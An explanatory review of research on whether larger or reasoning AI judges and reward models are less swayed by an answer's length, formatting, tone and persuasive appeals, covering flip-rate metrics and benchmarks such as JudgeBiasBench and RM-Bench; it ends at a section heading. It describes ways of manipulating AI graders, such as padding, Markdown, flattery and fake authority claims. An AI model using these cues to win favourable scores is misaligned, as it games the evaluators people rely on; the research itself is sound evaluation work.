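# Whether larger models and explicit reasoning make AI judges less swayed by style

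## What does it mean for an AI judge to be swayed by style?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the output of other language models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, grade answers to open-ended questions, and supply the training signal for new models, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, found that the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. It also found that judges tend to favour longer answers, even when a shorter one is clearer or more accurate.

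An AI judge's verdict can change with an answer's length, formatting or tone even when the substance stays the same. The obvious remedy is to use a larger model or one that reasons before it decides. Whether that works depends on what goes wrong when a judge follows style, and on how researchers measure it.

### How judges work

In single-answer scoring, the judge reads a question and one answer and returns a number. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, for example, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had models mark solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie.

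The effect of style depends a good deal on whether the judge compares two answers or scores each separately, so a figure from one format is no guide to the other. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took answers that a judge had ranked second and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when it scored each on its own. A judge forced to choose seems to pick a winner even when its preference is very slight. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that two OpenAI models regularly chose winners between answers even though the average scores they gave those answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten.

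A reward model is a judge that outputs a score with no written explanation. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build one. Developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, *r*, and train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked a winner. They model the probability that answer A beats answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the human choices as closely as possible. The finished reward model then scores the answers of another model in training, and that model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

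Suppose a user asks which number is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. One answer reads "0.9 is larger." The other opens with a bold heading, spends a paragraph on the decimal places, and concludes that 0.11 is without doubt the larger number. The second answer is wrong, but it looks like more work went into it. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) use short pairs of answers built on this comparison to illustrate the different style cues, which are features of an answer or its presentation that should not affect the verdict.

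| Style cue | What the wrong answer adds |
|---|---|
| Length | A preamble about examining the decimals in detail |
| Formatting | A bold heading and a bold conclusion |
| Confidence | "Undoubtedly" |
| Authority | A citation of an invented reference work |
| Emotional tone | Delight at the result |
| Flattery | Agreement with a user who already believes 0.11 is larger |

Some cues come from outside the answers, such as a note that 90% of people prefer the wrong one. The order of the two answers also affects verdicts, so careful researchers test each pair in both orders.

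A fair test has to change only the stylistic cue. This is hard because a longer answer, for example, usually contains more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each answer to add a feature, such as jargon or a list, and then rewrite the result to remove it. The same model has then rewritten both versions being compared, so any changes it makes to every text should cancel out.

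Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what the judge has to assess. In one of their tests, Tripathi and colleagues told judges to check only whether an answer followed its formatting instructions, so a confident tone was irrelevant. If a judge is told simply to pick the better answer, it is harder to say which features are irrelevant. A numbered list can be easier to read, and people often like one. An ideal judge can also be persuaded. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a court has to be open to good arguments without deciding cases on the skill of the advocates. The term "style susceptibility" should therefore cover only changes in a judge's assessment that the substance does not justify.

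### Bias and error

A judge that picks the 0.11 answer may be unable to compare decimals, in which case it would also fail if both answers were plain. Or it may pick 0.9 when both answers are plain and switch when the wrong one is given a heading. Zhou and colleagues call the first failure "judgment error" and the second "judgment bias". In their notation, an ideal verdict depends only on Q, the quality of each answer at the task. A real verdict can also depend on Z, the answers' irrelevant attributes, and on C, the context around them. Bias is a systematic change in the verdict when Z or C changes and Q does not. Error is a bad estimate of Q, as when a judge accepts that the square root of 36 is 7. Zhou and colleagues object, with some justification, that earlier benchmarks counted errors like this as bias.

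Larger models should make fewer errors as judges because they know more and calculate better, but this doesn't imply that they will stop giving credit for a bold heading.

How often style flips a judge's verdict depends on both its preference for style and its ability to recognize the correct answer. Suppose a judge gives a one-point bonus for polish, and the wrong answer is the polished one. If the judge is weak at decimals, it may put the correct answer only half a point ahead before the bonus, which then puts the wrong answer half a point ahead. A stronger judge that puts the correct answer three points ahead will still have it two points ahead after the same bonus. The stronger judge flips less often although its bonus for polish is the same, and it will still flip on any question hard enough to shrink its lead below one point. A falling flip rate is therefore weak evidence that the preference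 for style has gone away.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide some empirical support for this picture in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They found that cues swayed judges more on pairs drawn from human preference data than on maths and science questions. They suggest that the answers in the preference pairs are closer in quality, so a cue can more easily change the verdict.

One case fits neither category neatly. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to elementary maths questions that it could solve when asked separately. The content of the answers apparently misled it, rather than their length or tone. A model can therefore fail to use an ability it has when judging, and reasoning before the verdict is supposed to prevent this.

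### What makes a judge "better"

Size means a model's number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Capability means how well the model performs, which for a judge usually means how often it picks the right answer when no cue is present. Generation is the model's place in a series of releases. These three tend to rise together, so comparing an old small model with a new large one cannot separate their effects. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tried to separate size from generation. They compared Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters with successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, and concluded that the two kinds of upgrade are not interchangeable. They draw no causal conclusion from the MiniMax series, because it was not a controlled experiment.

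Training data is another variable, and an important one for reward models, which learn their preferences directly from human choices. Wang and colleagues controlled for it unusually well by training models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters from one series on the same data. They tested the models as the amount of data grew.

Reasoning also comes in two forms, prompted and trained. Any ordinary model can produce a chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its final answer, if the prompt asks for one. Ye and colleagues, for instance, told judges to solve the question themselves step by step before comparing the two answers. Developers train a reasoning model, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. That training may change the model in other ways too, so if a reasoning model is harder to sway than some other judge, the cause might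 be the reasoning, the extra training or the base model. The most informative comparison uses a matched pair, two judges from the same base model or series of which only one reasons before answering.

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it, but may still be a rationalisation that justifies the verdict on grounds other than the cue that produced it.

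### Measuring the effect

In a hypothetical test, a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer known to be right, and picks the right one in 80 pairs. The experimenter then adds a style cue to the wrong answer in every pair and runs the judge again. Twelve of the 80 right verdicts become wrong, and five of the 20 wrong ones become right.

| | Right with the cue | Wrong with the cue | Total |
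|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| **Wrong without it** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The flip rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong, here 12 out of 80, or 15%. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, as the bias sensitivity rate. Consistency is the share of all verdicts that stay the same, whether right or wrong, here 83% (68 right and 15 wrong out of 100). Ye and colleagues call this the robustness rate. Accuracy falls 7 points, from 80% to 73%.

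All three numbers describe the same judge, and each leaves something out. The flip rate excludes the 20 pairs that the judge got wrong at the start. Judges differ in which pairs they get right, so the flip rates of two judges are calculated on different sets of pairs. The flip rate also counts random changes in verdict, so a judge that tossed a coin would have a flip rate of 50% even if it had no preference for style.

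Five verdicts moved the other way, from the wrong answer to the right one. Because the cue was on the wrong answer, these switches went against it and probably reflect noise or a dislike of the cue. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired data that Zhou and colleagues also use, measures whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would allow. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would arise by chance about one time in seven, which is too often to rule chance out. With ten times as many pairs and the same proportions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. How strongly a 15% flip rate suggests that the cue swayed the judge therefore depends on the number of pairs and on how many verdicts moved the other way.

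Consistency doesn't show the direction in which verdicts change. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 100% in this experiment, even though it would be useless. Like the flip rate, consistency is also affected by random variation between runs, which can be substantial. Yagubyan put 29 questions to two judges 50 times each and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. (Yagubyan calls this a flip rate too, though no cue is involved.) The answers were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied at random between runs, so some of that instability may be a preference for one position. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Haldar and Hockenmaier ran Qwen3-32B three times on the same pairs of conversations, and it gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

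A judge can change its verdict even when nothing in the input changes, so the effect of a style cue should be measured against a plain rerun. Ye and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-4-Turbo. On preference data, it kept 84.6% of its verdicts after an answer gained a fake citation and 85.6% on a plain rerun, so rerun variation alone could account for almost all of the changes. On factual questions, it kept 65.3% when an answer took on an emotional tone and 99.0% on a rerun, which leaves almost all of the drop to be explained by the tone.

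Much of the randomness comes from temperature, a setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most probable next word. In an audit of essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs to temperature, depending on the judge. Temperature had little effect on how harshly each judge marked. Averaging many runs will therefore remove noise and give a more precise measure of any systematic preference, but it won't reduce that preference.

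When style's effect is measured by the fall in accuracy, random changes in the judge's verdicts partly cancel out. But effects of style can cancel too. If twenty correct verdicts became wrong and twenty wrong ones became correct, accuracy would stay the same. A fall in accuracy also doesn't show whether the judge has become worse at telling good work from bad or has only become more lenient or strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) borrows a distinction from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a signal from noise. A judge that accepts or rejects work has a sensitivity, its ability to tell good from bad, and a criterion, the amount of evidence it needs before it rejects. Suppose a judge accepts 80 of 100 good answers and rejects 80 of 100 bad ones. Polished writing then makes it more lenient, so it accepts 92 of the good answers but rejects only 61 of the bad. Accuracy drops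 from 80% to 76.5%, but on the theory's standard assumptions the judge's sensitivity is unchanged, and the drop comes entirely from the shift in its criterion.

### Three expectations about stronger judges

One view is that more capable judges will rely less on stylistic cues because they can assess the substance. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models trained on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with users' votes deciding the winner. Early in training, a model picked the winner 82% of the time when the winner was the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. As training continued, the first figure stayed roughly steady while the second rose. The models' choices became less closely linked to length or formatting, both with more data and with larger models. If this view fully explains the effect of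 style, flip rates should keep falling as judges get larger, and fall fastest where answers are easy to check.

A less hopeful view is that judges learn a preference for style from people, and that a larger model will learn it at least as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. Where only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Under the training rule given above, a reward model with no other information about the answers would best fit those choices by adding about 0.64 points for structure. Some of the structured answers were no doubt better, so this figure overstates the pure effect of style. But the models favoured style more than the people did. On the rewritten pairs, the five features studied had, on average, a slight negative correlation with human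 choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with a reward model's (+0.36). Even the results of Wang and colleagues are compatible with this view, since the users' votes themselves favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers. A model that predicted the votes perfectly would reproduce that preference. Flip rates would then level off above zero, and better data would lower them more than additional parameters would.

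Stronger judges may also respond more to some cues. Flattery and appeals to loyalty only work on a judge that recognises them, and a larger model understands rhetoric better. Tripathi and colleagues suggest this to explain why a Llama model with 70 billion parameters favoured flattering answers more than one with 3 billion did. Their evidence is thin, because in their other test flattery flipped 32% of the larger model's verdicts and 34% of the smaller one's. A better hint comes from Hwang and colleagues, who had models grade maths solutions that all contained mistakes. Telling the grader that a solution's method matched reasoning it had supported before raised the scores from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by 3.0% to 5.4% across six sets of problems, compared with 1.6% to 3.4% for the 14-billion version. A plea about difficult circumstances raised the smaller model's scores on five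 of the six sets and lowered the larger model's on all six. The shifts are small and come from a single pair of models, but the larger one was plainly responding to the rhetoric. If the pattern is general, larger models could be less swayed by length but more swayed by persuasion, and a benchmark that averaged over all its cues would show little change.

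## Are larger and newer judges less swayed by length and formatting?

Early results strongly suggested that larger and newer judges are less swayed by length. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on answers to MT-Bench, their set of 80 open-ended questions. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding any information, and pasted the reworded list in front of the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

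The test used only 23 answers, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The weaker judges weren't choosing at random either, because they called a tie whenever they were given two identical answers. It's less clear why GPT-4 did better. It may have been less swayed by length, or just better at detecting that a list repeated itself.

A year later Ye and colleagues tested subtler padding by having a language model lengthen one of two answers to a maths or science question without adding anything new. They then measured how often the judges' verdicts stayed the same. ChatGPT kept 90.0% of its verdicts, GPT-4-Turbo 91.5% and GPT-4o 97.7%. All three kept at least 99% when they judged the original answers again, so random variation explains little of the change. Among these OpenAI models, the newer judges were steadier. But Qwen2-72B, a much newer model than ChatGPT, kept only 88.4%. Ye and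 colleagues concluded that more advanced models are not always more reliable judges. Their clearest example was emotional tone, which affected GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts more than ChatGPT's.

They also found that as answers grew longer without getting better, some judges came to prefer them and others turned against them. Measuring consistency does not reveal this difference.

### Flip rates on JudgeBiasBench

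Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, records the direction of each change and covers a wider range of judges. For each cue, they drew 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset in which people marked the better of two answers. For length, formatting and the other wording cues, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both answers, removing the cue from the better one and adding it to the worse one. In the length test, for example, the better answer gets shorter and the worse one gets longer.

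Because rewriting can damage the better answer, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every rewritten pair and kept only the pairs where its verdict still matched the human label. That left 291 of the 500 length pairs and 304 of the 500 formatting pairs.

The filter discards pairs where Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with the human label. This sensibly removes pairs where the rewrite spoiled the better answer, but it also removes pairs where the extra length swayed Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on the remaining pairs, its flip rate on these cues would be close to zero by construction, and any judge with similar preferences will look steadier than it is. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how well strong judges resist these cues.

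The table below shows Zhou and colleagues' results for general-purpose models. Accuracy is the share of length pairs that each judge got right before the rewrite.

| Judge | Accuracy without the cue | Flip rate, length | Flip rate, formatting | Flip rate, all 12 cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.3% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 36.2% | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
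| Kimi K2 | 84.9% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| o4-mini | 89.0% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.2% |

Averaged over all the cues, the flip rate falls from 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the four judges with high accuracy are all near the low end of that range. GPT-3.5-Turbo's flip rate on length is 66.0%, above the 50% expected from random choice, so it preferred long answers.

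The pattern is much less clear for length. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most accurate judge on these pairs before the rewrite, but it then lost 30.5% of its correct verdicts, nearly three times the share that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost from almost the same starting accuracy. That is about 79 verdicts against 29, a far larger difference than chance would produce. On formatting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flips more often than o4-mini. The two judges seem to have different stylistic biases, because if susceptibility were simply a by-product of poor judgment, they should have flipped about equally often on both cues.

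The two Qwen models are close in size and a generation apart. The newer one flipped about half as often on formatting. It did no better on length, where its flip rate was slightly higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

Small models trained specifically as judges did worse than general-purpose ones. Auto-J-13B flipped 73.8% of its correct verdicts on length, and Prometheus-7B had the highest overall flip rate of any judge, 42.4%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this training teaches judges to rely on superficial correlations. These models are also small and fairly old, which may account for some of the gap.

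Across all 12 cues and 4,504 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, which lowered its accuracy by 21.5 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of only 2.1 points. Most of a strong judge's remaining flips therefore offset each other, leaving only a modest net shift toward the cue. The filter exaggerates this somewhat because it is more likely to keep pairs that a strong judge gets right after the rewrite.

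Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning for the low flip rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. But Kimi K2, a very large non-reasoning model from Moonshot, has an overall flip rate of 12.4%, nearly the same as o4-mini's, and its flip rate on length is less than half of o4-mini's. It also has a net accuracy loss of 2.2 points, compared with 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.5 for o4-mini. The weak judges that don't reason, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B, are also small or old. Reasoning may well help, but separating its effect from that of general capability would require comparing pairs of otherwise matched models, only one of which reasons.

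### The same size with different training data

Reward models make it easier to hold size fixed, because many developers start from the same base model. Zhou and colleagues tested two from the Skywork series, both built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The older one, v0.2, had an overall flip rate of 20.6%, and its successor, V2, had 11.4%. On formatting the rate fell from 46.8% to 20.4%, and on length from 22.2% to 15.5%. (Reward models score each answer separately, so three of the 12 cues don't apply to them, and their overall rates are not directly comparable with those in the table above.)

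The main difference between the two models is the data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) puts the v0.2 dataset at about 77,000 preference pairs. For V2, the developers selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. The newer model had over 300 times as much data, and it was more carefully chosen, so the comparison can't show whether quantity or selection mattered more.

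The cues also shifted the newer model's scores less. Before the rewrite, V2 scored the better answer 9.15 points higher on average, and the cues reduced that lead by 7%. In the older model's scores, the lead fell by 30%, from 8.23 points to 5.76. V2's verdicts changed from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times, a difference that chance could just about explain.

Changing the base model made almost no difference. Skywork's V2 reward model trained on Qwen3-8B also had an overall flip rate of 11.4%. On length, it flipped 12.5% of its correct verdicts, compared with 41.2% when Zhou and colleagues only prompted Qwen3-8B to pick the better answer. Part of that gap may come from the format, since judges tend to be easier to sway when they compare two answers side by side. Still, a model with 8 billion parameters can evidently be a fairly steady judge.

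An accurate judge can still be swayed by style. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, also built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, matched Skywork V2's accuracy without cues (83.1% against 83.0%). But its flip rate was 23.3% overall, about twice Skywork V2's, and 38.2% on length.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the training data. Their reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, had a flip rate of 33.3% when trained on ordinary preference pairs. When they added pairs in which a bad answer carried one of the cues and kept the training objective the same, the flip rate fell to 14.4%.

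Some of the improvement is probably an opposite bias, against long or nicely formatted answers. A judge that ignored these cues should do about equally well with and without them. The best of the retrained reward models, based on Llama 3.1, was right 77.2% of the time without the cues and 83.7% with them. In both the training pairs and the test, the worse answer nearly always has the cue, so a judge can gain accuracy by marking down any answer that has it. That bias would lead to mistakes when the better answer is the longer one.

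Some bias remains even with the V2 data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined five reward models, including three Skywork V2 models built on different base models, and found that length was among the biases that persisted.

### Larger models on the same data

The opposite experiment keeps the data fixed and changes the model size. The most useful benchmark for this is *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether reward models can spot small errors when style favors the wrong answer. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer that describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

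RM-Bench contains 1,327 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. For each answer, GPT-4o produced three versions: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. Every right version meets every wrong version, which gives nine pairings per prompt:

- **Easy:** the right answer has the more elaborate style.
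- **Normal:** the two styles match.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

In the chat section, for example, concise right answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), and detailed wrong ones average about 400.

A judge unaffected by style would score the same on all three splits. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and none came close to this. One of the leading models, an early Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, scored 46.6% on the Hard split, which is worse than guessing. Size did not obviously help. Nvidia's Nemotron reward model, with 340 billion parameters, averaged 69.5% across the three splits, compared with 70.1% for the Skywork model. But the two models had different training data, so the comparison is only a hint that size doesn't help.

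Wang, Donoway and Murfet ran a cleaner test in September 2026. They trained reward models from three sizes of Gemma 2 on the same data, the older Skywork set, and repeated each run five times. They also trained one from Llama 3.1.

| Base model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 85.8% | 67.2% | 41.5% | 44.3 points |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 points |
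| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 87.7% | 71.2% | 44.3% | 43.4 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86.2% | 71.5% | 46.6% | 39.6 points |

The larger model, with more than 13 times as many parameters, was 2.8 points more accurate on the Hard split and 4.0 points more accurate on the Normal split, where style can't help or hurt. Its gain on Hard could therefore come entirely from being better at recognizing correct answers. The gap between Easy and Hard, the best measure of reliance on style in these figures, hardly changed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better on Hard than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

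The results by subject fit the idea that style decides a verdict when the judge can't tell which answer is right. On code, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was close to guessing when the styles matched (52.2%). Its accuracy was 73.0% when style favoured the right answer and 29.1% when it favoured the wrong one. On harmful requests, where the right answer is a refusal, the same model scored 98.6% with matched styles and 96.9% on the Hard split, where style favours the wrong answer. The model could easily tell a refusal from dangerous instructions, so formatting made little difference to its accuracy.

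Maths was the worst subject, at 21.4% on the Hard split, even though maths answers are easy to check and style might be expected to matter least there. A reward model gives its score without writing out any working, so it can do little checking.

These results seem to conflict with the WorldPM experiments described earlier, in which reward models relied less on length and formatting as they grew. The amount of training data may explain the difference, since WorldPM's models trained on roughly 200 times as many pairs as the Gemma models. Perhaps a large model needs that many examples to learn to distinguish quality from the length and formatting that often accompany it, and with fewer it relies on those features instead. This is a guess, and testing it would require varying both model size and the amount of training data, then evaluating the models on RM-Bench.

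Wang, Donoway and Murfet also showed how much reweighting the same training data could change the performance of a model of fixed size. For each of about 74,500 training pairs, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the 9-billion-parameter model's performance on the three splits. They then raised the weight of pairs that favoured the Hard split at the expense of the Easy one, lowered the weight of pairs that did the reverse, and retrained the model. About 5% of the pairs ended up with a negative weight, and for those they swapped the winning and losing answers.

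Accuracy on the Hard split rose by 14.2 points, to 56.6%, about five times the gain from increasing model size from 2 to 27 billion parameters. With the same weights, the smallest Gemma model scored 57.6% and the largest 57.9%. Accuracy on the Easy split fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the average over all the splits stayed about the same. The model had lost much of its preference for style but was no better at finding the right answer, which is good evidence that the two are separable.

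Wang, Donoway and Murfet used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so some of the gain may be specific to that benchmark. The new weights also lowered accuracy by 44 points on the easy version of one kind of pair. In these pairs, the question sounded alarming but was harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the right answer was a helpful reply while the wrong one was a refusal. The researchers traced about two-thirds of the loss to some 2,100 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Their method had given these pairs less weight because it trained the model to rely less on length, which was a good clue to the better answer in these cases.

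### Has length stopped mattering?

A large comparison from spring 2026 seems to make much of this obsolete. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers. For each judge, they correlated the difference in the answers' lengths with the verdict. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103 (for GPT-4o-mini), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that sensitivity to length had fallen substantially in two model generations and no longer needs to be a main focus when validating judges. They caution that they used a single prompt, and that other prompts or tasks might give different results.

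Qwen3-8B appears in both studies. Norman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.0011 for it, among the lowest of the 21. On JudgeBiasBench, lengthening the worse answer flipped 41.2% of the model's correct verdicts.

JudgeBiasBench changes the length of answers and measures the effect on the verdict, while Norman and colleagues studied answers as models had originally written them, where length and quality are correlated. In such answers, a positive correlation between being longer and winning doesn't prove that the judge is biased. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 60 of 100 pairs. (In open preference datasets, people choose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time, according to Wang, Donoway and Murfet.) A judge that always picks the better answer will pick the longer one 60 times, and the correlation will be 0.2 even though length has no influence on the judge.

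A correlation of zero doesn't prove that length has no influence either, and here it is rather odd. The 21 judges agreed with human experts on 79% to 85% of the pairs in which the experts had a preference. If the experts favoured longer answers, as people usually do, the judges should have favoured them too.

The figures are also suspiciously close to zero. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a measured correlation about 0.02 away from a true value of zero, yet all 21 values are within about 0.01 of zero. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so their figures should be somewhat similar, but 21 different models would normally vary more than this. The differences are also too small to rank the judges, so GPT-4o-mini's highest figure doesn't set it apart from the others.

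The way the correlation was calculated may explain this pattern, though that is only a conjecture. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, but they don't specify how they combined the two runs. If they recalculated the length difference after the swap, a judge that always picks the longer answer would get a high correlation, because the longer answer wins both times. If they kept the original length difference but recorded which position won, that judge's recorded verdict would reverse in the swapped run, and the two runs would cancel. Any judge that stuck to its choice when the order changed would then get a correlation near zero, however much it liked long answers.

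### Equally good answers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) provides a useful check because all five of its judges also appear on Norman and colleagues' list. Soumik used pairs of answers that should tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was the other padded to about 2.8 times its length with elaboration that added no facts. In others, the same content appeared once in Markdown and once in plain prose. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so it runs from −1 to +1, and a judge with no preference gets 0.

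| Judge | Preference for length (Soumik) | Preference for Markdown (Soumik) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred padded answers, but Norman and colleagues' correlations for them are as tiny as the other judges'. Those correlations therefore miss a preference that shows up readily when answers are padded on purpose.

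The preference for length also depends on the model family. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer, though with only 50 pairs its score is not clearly different from zero. On 25 further pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, and all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. So the judges that favoured padding could still recognise a complete answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 did not penalise length as such. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, and people may pad differently.

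Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, and the exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model in the group. Google's larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was no less swayed than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scored a little higher for Markdown and also higher for length.

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. On average they chose the Markdown version 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Two annotators are too few to show how much people in general like Markdown, but the most partial judges chose it 40 percentage points more often than they did. When Soumik asked judges to analyse the answers step by step before deciding, the preference shrank from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik suggests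 giving both answers the same formatting before the judge sees them, so that a preference for Markdown can't affect the verdict.

These scores look much worse than the flip rates of strong judges on JudgeBiasBench, where formatting overturned between 12% and 22% of correct verdicts. The fixed bonus for polish described earlier would explain the difference, because neither answer in Soumik's pairs is better by enough to outweigh it. Much of the improvement in flip rates since GPT-3.5 could therefore come from judges getting better at spotting the right answer while their preference for formatting stays about the same. The Gemma results support this explanation. The Skywork comparison shows that the preference itself can shrink, but there it shrank because of the data.

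Comparisons between two strong models are especially exposed to this preference, since their answers are often close in quality.

There is little evidence about the newest judges. Of the comparisons above, only Norman and colleagues' includes models from 2026, the latest released in March. For these models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, it reports the length correlation but no measure of formatting. The most recent judges with an informative test of either length or formatting are Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, both from mid-2025.

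## Are larger judges less swayed by tone and persuasion?

Size may affect persuasion differently from length or formatting, because a judge has to understand an appeal in order to respond to it. The fullest test of persuasive wording is the maths-grading experiment by Hwang and colleagues. They took up to 100 problems from each of six sets, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college-level questions. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors in the calculation, the logic or the notation, and the researchers added persuasive wording of seven kinds:

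- **Consistency:** the judge has approved of similar solutions before.
- **Majority:** most people agree with the solution.
- **Flattery:** a judge this expert will appreciate the reasoning.
- **Reciprocity:** the writer took care over the solution and hopes for fair treatment in return.
- **Pity:** the writer tried hard, even if the solution has flaws.
- **Authority:** a maths expert has checked the solution.
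- **Identity:** a model built for logic should naturally agree.

Fourteen judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without the added wording. They had to reply with only a number, so they wrote no reasoning.

Every judge raised its scores in response to at least some of the appeals, but most of the increases were small. The consistency appeal had one of the larger effects on Qwen2.5-72B but added only 0.11 to 0.18 points. The largest increase came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which raised its scores on one set of problems by 53% when told that an expert had approved the solutions.

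The judges' leniency was a bigger problem than their response to persuasion. Without any persuasive appeals, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these wrong solutions 4.15 points on average and GPT-4o gave them 3.05. Some credit was fair, since the instructions also rewarded clarity and completeness. But the 1.1-point gap between the judges was several times larger than the effect of most appeals on either judge.

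Small effects can still decide a comparison. When Qwen2.5-14B compared pairs of solutions, adding the consistency appeal to one solution raised its win rate from 36% to 42%. Almost all of the gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%. Combining the consistency and identity appeals raised the same model's scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, about three times as much as the consistency appeal alone.

Hwang and colleagues did not test a neutral extra sentence, so some of these shifts may be a reaction to any added text.

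### Does size help?

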